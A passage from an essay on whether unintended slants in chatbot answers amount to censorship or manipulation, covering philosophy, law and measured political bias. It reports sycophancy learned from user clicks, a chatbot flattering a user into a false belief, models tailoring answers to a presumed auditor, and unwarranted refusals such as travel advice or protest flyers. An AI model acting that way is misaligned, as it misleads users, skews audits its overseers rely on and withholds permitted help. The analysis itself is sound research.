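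| Absurd results that help nobody | By-product | Nobody would ask for them | Google's instruction to show a range of people produced the Gemini soldiers |

In another case, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, they suspect because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. If so, the refusal was an unintended side effect of deliberate control, and can't be classed simply as an "instruction" or a "by-product".

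Where and when a model's answers change is probably a more reliable sign of deliberate control than their content or style. If the same model answers differently on two hosts, the training shared by both copies can't be the cause. Training also can't explain an overnight change if the developer hasn't replaced the model. The wording of answers and the topics a model avoids rule out much less, because ordinary tuning produces both.

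### How far behaviour can settle intent

Suppose an outsider finds that the dock strike chatbot never mentions the crane inspections on the developer's own website, but does mention them when another company hosts the same model. Suppose half of all deliberate instructions would leave this pattern, compared with one in ten by-products. The finding then multiplies the odds of an instruction by five. Somebody who began with a 20% suspicion (odds of 1 to 4) should now be about 56% sure, and somebody who began at 2% should be about 9% sure. These numbers are invented, but they show how two careful people can see the same answers and reasonably disagree because they started with different beliefs about the developer.

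More evidence can narrow the disagreement, but the outsider can't multiply by five for each new sign. Identical wording, a sharp boundary and a sudden onset aren't independent evidence, because a keyword filter would cause all three.

No audit of a model's answers can show whether its developer accepted an unintended effect or never noticed it. If a developer noticed that its quality filter had removed the union's forum and released the model anyway, the model would be the same as if nobody had noticed. At best, audits can show that a slant exists, suggest where it entered and make some explanations unlikely.

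The developer's internal records could settle much more. A dated history of the system prompt, with the author of and reason for each change, would show whether anyone had told the chatbot to avoid the inspections. Rating guidelines and the tuning examples would show whether raters had marked such answers down because they were instructed to or just because they disliked them. Lists of filtered sources would show whether the developer had filtered out the union's forum. An investigator would need test results, user complaints and staff messages about them to tell whether the developer had accepted an effect or failed to notice it.

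Chinese developers have to produce some of these records. Bit Wise reports that they submit their annotation rules, keyword lists and test questions when they apply under the draft standard. The 2023 rules also require them to explain their training data and labelling rules to inspectors. But the files go to the authorities that demand the censorship, and inspectors must keep the companies' commercial secrets, so the public usually can't see the best evidence of deliberate control.

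Records can be false or incomplete too. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could conceal non-compliant training data from regulators. Someone who wants a model's answers slanted may also never put that in writing. An instruction in the record is strong evidence that somebody intended the effect, but the less complete the record is, the less reassuring a missing instruction should be.

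## Is it censorship or manipulation if nobody meant it?

Suppose an investigator gets the complete records of the dock strike chatbot and finds no instruction to omit anything. The chatbot leaves out the overdue crane inspections because a quality filter removed the union's forum, and nobody at the company thought about the strike. The union calls this censorship, and the company replies that it has never censored anyone. They agree on the facts and disagree only about whether censorship has to be intentional.

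Researchers who audit models often leave intent out of their definitions because they can't observe it. That works for counting refusals, but it assumes without argument that intent isn't required, as the union holds.

### Censorship with and without a censor

On the narrow view, censorship is an authority's deliberate suppression of speech. China's content rules for chatbots are a clear case, but the authority needn't be a government. Wang and Göksel's *AI Alignment Is Censorship* defines censorship as the intentional suppression of content by states and corporations. One of its examples is a ChatGPT system prompt that, in the months before the 2024 American election, told the model to refuse general questions about how to vote. Whether private suppression deserves the same judgement as the state's is a separate dispute. J. P. Messina's 2024 book on that dispute, introduced in New Books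 Network's *Private Censorship*, covers employers, media companies and search engines.

One advantage of the narrow view is that there is always somebody to hold to account. People can dispute the censor's reasons or demand that the censor stop.

Its main weakness is that it ignores accidental omissions that look the same to users as ordered ones. Somebody who asks about the strike learns nothing about the cranes, whether a manager banned the subject or a filter removed it by accident. An authority can also suppress speech without ordering anyone to be silent. Ex Urbe's *Tools for Thinking About Censorship* recounts how Descartes took back a book from his publisher after hearing about Galileo's trial, and revised it to be more orthodox. The essay argues that the Inquisition held the trial to produce this kind of self-censorship. On this account, the Inquisition intended the suppression even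 though it never ordered Descartes to revise his book.

Developers may censor themselves too. Wang and Göksel point out that an American law largely protects social media companies from liability for what their users post, but may not protect developers from liability for what their models write. This gives developers a reason to suppress too much. If a worried legal team had the chatbot tuned to avoid accusations against companies, it could leave out the crane inspections even though no official wanted that.

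The wider view also counts the limits that markets, habits and institutions place on speech as censorship, even when there is no individual censor. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that fields such as journalism and academic life reward some ways of speaking, so people learn to abandon the others without anyone having to forbid them. The philosopher Judith Butler argued that norms about acceptable speech limit what people can say before they speak. Bunn (2015), in *Reimagining Repression*, surveys this work under the name "new censorship theory".

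A quality filter fits the theory very closely. Nobody forbids the dockworkers to write, but whether the model learns from their writing depends on a standard of good prose based on what other people like to read.

A definition this broad makes any selection censorship. A developer has to discard spam and duplicates, and a 200-word answer has to leave out most of what people know about a strike. If both count as censorship, the word no longer distinguishes a spam filter from a list of banned political keywords. A defender could reply that the aim is to notice who holds power over speech and then ask which exclusions are unjust. That's reasonable, but deciding which exclusions are unjust requires a standard of justice that the word "censorship" doesn't provide.

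The two views are easy to mix up, as Wang and Göksel do in their essay. They claim that all AI alignment is censorship and define censorship as intentional, but later ask how common "unintended censorship" is, which their own definition rules out.

The Oversight Board's study of refusals to criticise governments offers a compromise. Its term "censorship-by-proxy", quoted by Calvert (2026) in *Chilling Political Dissent*, describes models that extend one state's illegitimate restrictions to users in other countries. A government's attempt to silence its critics at home can lead a chatbot to refuse to help a protester in Brisbane, even if the developer never intended that.

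"Censorship by proxy" describes some cases well, such as the Chinese newspaper scripts that reach foreign models through the web. Applying it to the refusals goes beyond the evidence, because the Board admits that it can't determine their causes. The term fits if the models absorbed Thailand's law against insulting the king, but not if they refuse requests for protest flyers because flyers look like political campaigning, since then they aren't extending any state's restrictions. The many refusals about Taiwan, which enforces no law like Thailand's, can't be censorship by proxy in this sense.

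When nobody is known to have slanted an answer on purpose, words such as "omission" and "refusal" are safer than "censorship" or "manipulation" because they describe what the user didn't get without implying that someone is to blame.

### Can a chatbot manipulate when nobody wanted it to?

"Manipulation" raises the same problem, but philosophers have given more attention to unintended manipulation than to unintended censorship. In the test case of the retired crane driver, the developer trained its chatbot on thumbs-up clicks, and the chatbot learned to agree with whoever was asking, much as GPT-4o did in 2025. It tells the driver that the port company surely faked its inspection records, and he becomes more certain of it, although nobody at the developer wanted him to believe this.

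Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) surveys the main theories of manipulation, many of which require the manipulator to have an aim. Gregory Whitfield, for example, defines manipulation as an intentional attempt to change what somebody wants or does by methods that hide the manipulator's intentions. Massimo Renzo describes it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. By these definitions, the developer didn't manipulate the driver, because it meant to please him and had no plan to mislead him.

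Other definitions depend more on the result. Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as influence that makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically in ways that aren't in their interest. The flattery has made the driver's belief stronger than his evidence supports, so it probably qualifies, whatever anyone intended.

Marcia Baron takes a position in between, arguing that manipulation requires only the aim of getting people to do what you want and recklessness about how you do it. The developer did want users to click thumbs-up and come back. Recklessness usually means knowing about a risk and going ahead anyway, so Baron's conditions are plausibly met if the staff had discussed the danger that clicks would reward flattery, but they aren't met if that danger had never occurred to anyone.

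Kate Manne argues that manipulation doesn't need a conscious intention. Her character Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. The gifts work as an attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously mean them that way. A company could be like Joan if its staff sincerely talked about helping users while every decision followed the usage figures. But an unrecognised motive seems to explain Joan's gifts. If the staff would be horrified to discover their model's flattery, there may be no such motive. Manne's example is therefore better evidence that manipulators can deceive themselves than that manipulation can happen without any motive.

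Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replaces the wish to mislead with carelessness. On his account, somebody manipulates you if two conditions hold:

- they aim for you to do, think or feel something, and use some method to bring it about;
- they disregard whether that method reveals to you any reasons you may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator in this sense needn't lie or be lazy. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested sloppiness and manipulators often plan with great care.

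The developer wanted users to feel satisfied and used clicks to choose answers that would achieve that. If clicks were the only training signal, it would have used a flattering answer whether or not the answer gave the driver any reason to be satisfied. On Klenk's account, that is manipulation even though nobody schemed. If the developer also rewarded accuracy, as OpenAI did, it wasn't wholly indifferent to whether users had such a reason. Klenk holds that an action either is manipulative or isn't, which leaves it unclear how much concern for reasons is enough to avoid manipulation.

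Klenk's account still requires an aim, and the developer's aim was satisfaction. The developer manipulated the driver into clicking, but the driver's new certainty about the inspection records was a side effect. This distinction matters for the other kinds of slant. A developer whose filter dropped the union's forum wasn't trying to make users think or feel anything about the strike, so a slant from training text doesn't count as manipulation even on Klenk's fairly generous definition. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests starting from a broader category, non-accidental influence, which includes recommender systems and generative AI. A slant that recurs in thousands of answers is hardly an accident, but the category also includes honest persuasion, so a slant can belong to it without being manipulative.

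Klenk's definition counts parents as manipulative when they steer small children without explaining why. Klenk accepts this because he uses "manipulation" as a morally neutral word. People who accuse a chatbot of manipulation usually mean it as a criticism, so they would need a further argument to show that the chatbot's indifference was wrong.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Other theories define manipulation by its secrecy. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum call it "hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A 2026 study of chatbots, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. The driver probably doesn't know that other people's clicks shaped the answer, so the flattery looks manipulative on this view.

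Klenk objects that the manipulation would then disappear as soon as the driver found out, even if the developer changed nothing, and that the victim would be partly responsible for preventing it. In one of his examples, an expert in online marketing keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. A user who has read about flattering chatbots could be in the same position, and warnings didn't protect people in the experiments with slanted writing assistants.

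*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might include, but doesn't settle on one definition. The flattering chatbot has some of these features more clearly than others.

| Feature | Meaning | The flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour increases the system's reward in training | Present, because agreement earns more clicks |
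| Intent | The system acts as if it were planning how its behaviour will affect some objective | Uncertain, because agreeing with everyone may be only a habit |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Present for most users, though some know that chatbots flatter |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the influence | Depends on what the driver would have believed otherwise |

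"Intent" here means the program's own intent, and the word doesn't imply that the program is conscious. Ashton, one of the paper's co-authors, has proposed a test based on criminal law. A system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The chatbot could have given a different answer, and it benefited from approval in training. Foresight is harder to establish because nobody can directly read a language model's expectations from its parameters.

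Williams and colleagues trained a model that singled out vulnerable users. This looks more like intent than general flattery does, because the targeting was systematic, and Carroll and colleagues want the idea of intent to separate systematic behaviour from chance. Still, a model could learn to associate certain cues with certain answers without planning anything.

Defining manipulation without reference to intent also causes problems. During training, a system sometimes tries actions more or less at random, and one of these could happen to be covert, harmful and rewarded. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counted a single accident of this kind as manipulation would be too lax. They also insist that designers remain responsible for making a system safe even if it has "intent".

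So the verdicts differ mostly over who did the manipulating. Noggle lists several ways to handle algorithms that nobody meant to be manipulative. One is to say they manipulate in a looser sense of the word. Another is to trace the manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. The second suits the flattering chatbot better, because the designer could have acted differently. The verdict then depends on how much care a developer owes its users, which changes once the developer has found the problem.

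### When a developer knows and does nothing

In a story from Noggle's survey, Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway, but that doesn't excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. The story is a reply to the argument that deliberate framing must be harmless because some framing is unavoidable. Developers are often more like a Jones who notices that his rucksack is pushing a stranger towards the open door, and leaves it there because moving it would be awkward.

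Suppose the developer of the dock strike chatbot tests the model, finds that 70 of 100 answers leave out the union's safety complaints, and releases it anyway. Whether the omission is still unintended depends on how intending an outcome differs from foreseeing it and from neglecting it.

People intend an effect if it is their goal or their means to the goal. A useful test is whether their plan would fail if the effect didn't happen. They merely foresee an effect if they expect it but don't need it. They neglect it if they don't know about it but would have found it with reasonable checks.

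If the next version of the chatbot unexpectedly mentioned the inspections, nobody at the company would be disappointed, so even after the test, the omission is foreseen but not intended. The company could still truthfully say "we didn't intend this", but that would be misleading, because most people would take it to mean "we didn't know".

Flattery is different because it can be useful to the developer. Suppose the developer finds that its chatbot agrees with false claims, and that users who hear agreement return more often. If the developer keeps the flattery to avoid losing that usage, the flattery has become a means to a goal. The developer now intends the flattery, despite never having instructed the model to flatter. If the developer leaves the model alone only because the available fix makes it worse at mathematics, the developer foresees the flattery but still doesn't intend it.

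A company that looks for slants in its chatbot's answers becomes responsible for those it finds. This would penalize testing if companies that never looked could always plead ignorance, but skipping an easy and obvious test is neglect, so ignorance is no excuse in that case. This removes most of the advantage of not looking. No one can test everything, though, and it would be unreasonable to blame a developer for not checking its chatbot's account of a single strike in one port town.

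A test can become obvious as evidence becomes public. Before the Oversight Board published its study in July 2026, an American developer might honestly have said that nobody had noticed its model refusing criticism of Thailand's king more often than criticism of Britain's. A developer that releases a new model with the same gap today either knows about it or should have checked.

Developers can also be justified in accepting a slant they foresee, because a quick correction may create a worse problem, as Google's did when Gemini drew ethnically diverse Nazi soldiers. Doctors prescribe drugs with known side effects for similar reasons. But doctors are expected to tell patients about them, and a developer that has measured a slant could likewise publish the result.

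### Intent and effect in the law

Legal systems differ on whether they require intent, even where the harm is the same. Carroll and colleagues note that manipulating a financial market is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, while Britain has no such requirement. Rules for AI also differ on whether intent is required.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective "or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to an explanatory recital, the provider needn't have intended the harm.

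The words "or the effect" seem to cover a chatbot that learned to flatter by accident. But "purposefully" applies to the technique, and it isn't obvious that a technique nobody chose can be purposeful. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was final, proposes a reading that would cover some of these cases. It treats a system as having intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. On that reading, the purpose could be the model's own. If the purpose has to be a person's, the ban may not cover accidental flattery.

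The requirement of significant harm excludes most slanted answers, such as a one-sided account of a dock strike, but it might not exclude a chatbot's praise for someone who stopped taking psychiatric medication.

American federal policy puts more weight on intent. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that federal agencies buy. It bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Procurement guidance carries this requirement into contracts. A slant absorbed from the web wouldn't violate it, because nobody encoded the slant on purpose. Leaving a slant in place after measuring it probably wouldn't either, since "encode" suggests doing something. But the order also requires truthful answers to factual questions, regardless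 of intent.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, proposed a broader policy on 1 July 2026. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model away from what they reasonably expect, even if the company is trying to comply with a state law such as Colorado's AI act. The FTC's press release (2026) says the agency is concerned about companies that distort answers to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives.

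Lawyers read the proposal differently. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* says it applies to companies that intentionally steer answers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) similarly says the proposal focuses on whether companies design systems to pursue undisclosed objectives. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that any perceived bias could lead to an inquiry, and that businesses that fine-tune or deploy somebody else's model would also be at risk.

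These readings are compatible. A slant that outsiders can measure might be enough to start an inquiry, and the company's internal records would then help show whether anyone had steered the model.

A company could be in legal trouble for what it tells customers even if it didn't steer its chatbot's answers. Carroll and colleagues cite work by Willis, who found that most American laws on deceptive trade practices don't require intent, although courts still treat proof of it as important evidence. A developer that measured a strong slant in its chatbot and then advertised it as objective might therefore mislead consumers. Willis also warns that the usual test, how a reasonable person would understand a message, works badly when a company tailors each message to one person. The crane driver and the retired manager would get opposite accounts of the strike, and the company might not be able to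 reconstruct what it had told either of them.

The FTC says companies may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about their models' aims. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) likewise interprets the proposal as calling for disclosure rather than a ban. If censorship or manipulation is an unintended by-product, the developer has no aim to disclose, but it could still publish its measurements.

Under rules about steering, correcting an unintended slant could also attract more suspicion than the slant itself, because the correction is deliberate. A developer that retrained its chatbot to mention the crane inspections would have changed the chatbot's political content on purpose. The developer could answer that users expect accuracy and that the inspections were overdue. That defence would be harder to make if the correction concerned values, such as how to weigh safety against jobs.

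The policy statement was still a proposal when Calvert wrote about it on 5 August 2026, after the comment period had ended on 31 July. BCLP notes that even a final policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency issues.

Calvert calls the FTC's premise speculative. All but one of its examples are hypothetical, he writes, and its idea of what consumers reasonably expect is vague. He contrasts this with the Oversight Board's data on refusals, which he thinks show a real problem. His complaint about the evidence is fair, but undisclosed steering does happen, as the instruction about Musk and Trump in Grok's system prompt showed. The proposal's more serious weakness is that a rule aimed at steering would miss most of the slants researchers have traced to training text, and many of those that come from tuning.

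The Board's own remedies have a similar gap. Among other things, it wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect their models' answers, and to publish policies for demands that conflict with human rights law. This would help expose a secret agreement with a government. But if a model learned from its training text that people go to prison for insulting Thailand's king, the company would have no government request to disclose.

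## Can developers remove a slant they did not intend?

To correct the chatbot's account of the dock strike, its developer could change the training text, the tuning or the system prompt. Real developers have tried all three, but few have tested whether the changes worked.

### Changing the training text

A slant is easiest to remove when the developer knows its cause. If a quality filter dropped the union's forum, the developer can put the forum back before training the next model.

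Propaganda is harder to remove. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe an open-weight base model for 34 European languages from the Latvian company Tilde. They filtered its training text because Russian state-controlled media fill the web with falsehoods that reach language models. They first used blacklists to remove websites that spread propaganda, many of them banned in the EU, but still found strongly pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian text in what remained. Text from state media had probably spread to other websites, as the Chinese scripts did.

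The team then used an algorithm to sort the Russian text into 200 clusters based on which words tend to occur together. They removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

These clusters group texts by subject rather than opinion. A Russian exile's article against the war probably shares most of its keywords with a Kremlin article for it, so the filter would tend to remove both. It would therefore cut the weight of Russian writing about the war to almost nothing rather than rebalance it, leaving the model to rely on what the other languages contain. It would also remove supportive Russian writing about gay people along with hostile writing.

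Nobody has shown that the filter changed the model's political answers. The team's benchmarks covered grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge. Training two smaller models, one with the filter and one without, would be a more realistic test than training a second full-size copy without it, because the first took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

A filter like this is itself a deliberate choice of viewpoint, and its choice of banned websites partly follows the decisions of a government regulator. Tilde can reply that leaving the text in would have preserved a slant that another government had created on purpose, and that it has published what it removed and why. Publishing this is a good answer to a charge of secrecy, but it doesn't make the filter impartial. A filter that removed scripted or mass-copied text regardless of its subject or message would be easier to defend.

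Changing the weight of whole languages in the training data doesn't help much either. Tilde repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times to improve the model's command of them, and Serbian text appeared 2.17 times on average. But repeating all the Serbian text doesn't change the share that comes from state media. Tilde describes filtering by subject only for Russian text.

Adding training text may work better than deleting it. In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the models' bad choices far more than removing most discussion of AI did. For a political dispute, though, someone would have to decide what the added documents should argue.

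### Training for even-handedness

Changing a model's tuning costs much less than changing its pretraining. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", in which the company writes descriptions of desirable traits and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit them. One trait is answering in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal. Another is the belief that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". A model that followed this second trait literally could leave the crane driver with a false belief about the inspection records, although Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate.

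Anthropic measures the result with pairs of requests from opposite sides. In the dock strike case, one user might ask for an essay blaming the union and another for one blaming the port company. A grading model checks whether both get similar depth, engagement and evidence. Across 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and says three outside organisations are working with the company on a broader review.

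Anthropic wrote the traits and the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of the pairs it checked, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time, which makes the choice of grader less worrying. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says GPT-5 was sometimes too generous and passed some pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but never did what the user asked. The difference in settings is a bigger problem, because Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that asks for balance but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic also gives no scores for Claude without the character training, so we can't tell how much the training achieved.

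A chatbot could score perfectly on paired requests, which measure how well it helps each side, and still show a slant when the user hasn't picked a side. For example, it could write equally good essays for and against a strike, yet describe the event as "the strike that cost the town its port" when someone asks what happened.

OpenAI's test covers more of this. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looks for five faults:

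- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying it;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side;
- refusing without a good reason.

Among the older models, GPT-4o's bias score was as high as 0.107 and o3's as high as 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower, but OpenAI doesn't identify which changes in training were responsible. Angry questions produced the most bias, and liberal ones moved the answers further than conservative ones.

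OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. The estimate would allow bias in up to 1% of political answers if one answer in a hundred were political, and up to 10% if only one in a thousand were. The test leaves out web search.

### Asking for balance in the prompt

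The most convincing evidence for any remedy comes from giving the same model different instructions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control. Participants didn't know which model had written each answer. GPT-5.4 wrote several answers to each of 200 questions: a normal one, one arguing for each side, and a "balanced" one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

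| Answer | Approval from the conservative side (0–100) | Approval from the liberal side (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, normal | 60 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 74 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 47 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 68 | 69 |
| Grok 4.1, normal | 60 | 61 |

The instruction cut a 12-point gap to one point. Approval was about six points lower than when the model told people what they wanted to hear. That drop is small enough for many users to accept, but it also means that a developer who trains on clicks would reward flattery. On abortion, approval among conservatives fell much more, by 26%, apparently because some people disapproved of including the other side at all.

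Developers can easily add a system prompt or leave it out. Businesses that build on Claude don't have to follow Anthropic's standards of balance. A system prompt, like tuning, may also leave a partisan structure in place inside the model.

### What outsiders find

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, also relied on users' perceptions, asking 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. A prompt asking for neutrality made the answers seem more neutral and made Republicans modestly more interested in using the models. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's.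 xAI's models had the second strongest, despite Musk's promises of unbiased answers.

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* tested newer models, and its results look much worse than the companies' own. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time. Business Today adds that Grok gave only right-leaning arguments in 33% of its answers, while GPT-5.5 did so in 3% and Claude and Gemini never did.

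GPT-5.5's 3% was a single answer, so each model seems to have given only about 30 answers. If so, Claude and Grok differed by one answer on left-leaning arguments. The differences between GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini are too large to dismiss because of the small number of answers.

Comparing three of these tests shows how much the result depends on the measure:

| Company | Equal help for both sides (November 2025) | Both sides within one answer (June 2026) | Liberal approval minus conservative approval (May 2026) |
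|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 93% | 7 points |
| xAI | 96% | 27% | 1 point |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 57% | 6 points |
| OpenAI | 89% | 17% | 12 points |

The columns come from Anthropic, the *Post* and Stray and colleagues, who each tested different versions of the models. OpenAI's models came last on all three measures. The rank of xAI's models varied the most, because Grok's slants partly cancel out in an average. Grok often argues for one side, but which side depends on the issue, so a user who asks it one question still gets a slanted answer.

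The questions also matter. Anthropic's pairs include many requests to argue a case, and a good response to such a request needn't mention the other side. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its answers to them. The *Post* asked for positions on policy. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a news aggregator's summary, the *Post* also limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for two sides, and used the models' programming interfaces, which normally bypass the system prompts in the companies' own apps. These conditions don't fully explain the other models' lower rates of presenting both sides, because Gemini did so 93% of the time under the same conditions.

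*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that 66 models leaned left on a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire but looked more centrist on real Swiss referendums, so the slant they showed depended on the questions. Forced-choice quizzes restrict answers even more.

A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be running the test. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models predicted 75% of the time that a person who gave no introduction would prefer the answer typical of Democrats. Saying that the question came from an ordinary American hardly changed the answers, while identifying the asker as a conservative partisan changed them about 13 times as much. Part of the slant that an audit measures could therefore come from the model adjusting its answers to suit the presumed auditor.

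Human raters can be influenced by what they have heard about a model. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to call ChatGPT biased against their party after researchers told them it was. A news story can therefore increase perceived slant even if the model hasn't changed. This is a reason to hide the model's name from raters, as Stray and colleagues did.

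### Rival standards of neutrality

Better questions and judges wouldn't settle what a neutral answer is. Four common standards give different instructions, especially when the question is partly about facts:

| Standard | "Is climate change occurring?" | "Should the United States keep the death penalty?" |
|---|---|---|
| Balance between the sides | Give doubters equal space | Give the best case for each side |
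| Agreement with the public | Yes, wherever most people accept it | Yes, since polls have shown majority support for decades |
| Agreement with experts | Yes | Report the research on deterrence, which can't show whether executions are just |
| Declining to answer | Withhold an established fact | Take no side and leave the user without arguments |

Expert agreement is clearly the best standard for the climate question, and balance is probably the best for the death penalty. Public opinion is a poor guide to both. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's values differ from those of the average American, but this difference is a fault only if a model ought to share the majority's values. A model that followed public opinion would also have to take different positions on the death penalty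 in countries where majority opinion differs.

Declining to answer would count as a fault in both companies' tests, and it withholds facts a user could use to form a view, though it looks safest for a developer and does avoid taking a side. Stray and colleagues make a similar point about a chatbot that never persuades anyone, since it would have to hide the information most likely to change somebody's mind.

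They propose a more precise version of balance, "maximum equal approval". It rules out any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The best remaining answer is the one for which the two sides' approval is closest. In the table of approval scores, Grok's normal answers are as evenly liked as GPT-5.4's balanced ones, but both sides like them about eight points less, so they are ruled out. A refusal that both sides disliked equally would be ruled out for the same reason. The balanced answer was best by this standard on 60% of the issues.

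However, people can approve of an answer that isn't true, and Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues that depend on values. They still expect the method to favour facts, because people object to misleading arguments from the other side. This is untested, and people may object less to misleading arguments from their own side.

Many questions involve both facts and values. Records can settle whether the port company missed its crane inspections, but whether the strike was worth losing the container trade depends partly on people's values. A chatbot that gave equal space to the inspection log and the company's denial would still favour the company, even though its answer was balanced.

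Someone also has to decide which positions count as sides. When the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. That answer passed the test of balance, but many people would think worse of Gemini for giving it. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position if enough people hold it, which is a usable rule but makes inclusion depend on popularity. Hall, one of Westwood's co-authors, warns in Harrison's article that neutrality can reinforce the status quo, and advises companies to decide which values they won't be neutral about.

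### Telling users what remains

Some slant will remain whichever standard a developer chooses, but the developer can tell users about it. A summary of the training data would help outsiders trace where a slant came from. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.5* (2026), a safety report on the model, has a section on data and training. A useful summary should give each source's share of the text in every language, before and after filtering. Tilde comes closer to this than most, giving token counts for each language and an estimate of how much Russian text its subject filter removed.

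Chatbots could also show a notice when an answer rests on state media. This is feasible for web search, because the software can record which pages it retrieved. It's much harder for pretraining, because a model keeps no record of where it learned a phrase. People would also argue about the labels, as the reclassification of Radio Free Asia shows. A notice may not protect readers either, because warnings didn't stop slanted writing assistants from shifting people's opinions. Retrieving a second source that the government doesn't control would probably help more than a label.

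The Oversight Board wants reports of government requests. These reports should also list any government blacklists the developer chose to use, as Tilde did, even if nobody formally asked it to. To reveal refusals that no government asked for, a company would have to publish refusal rates by country for each new version of its model.
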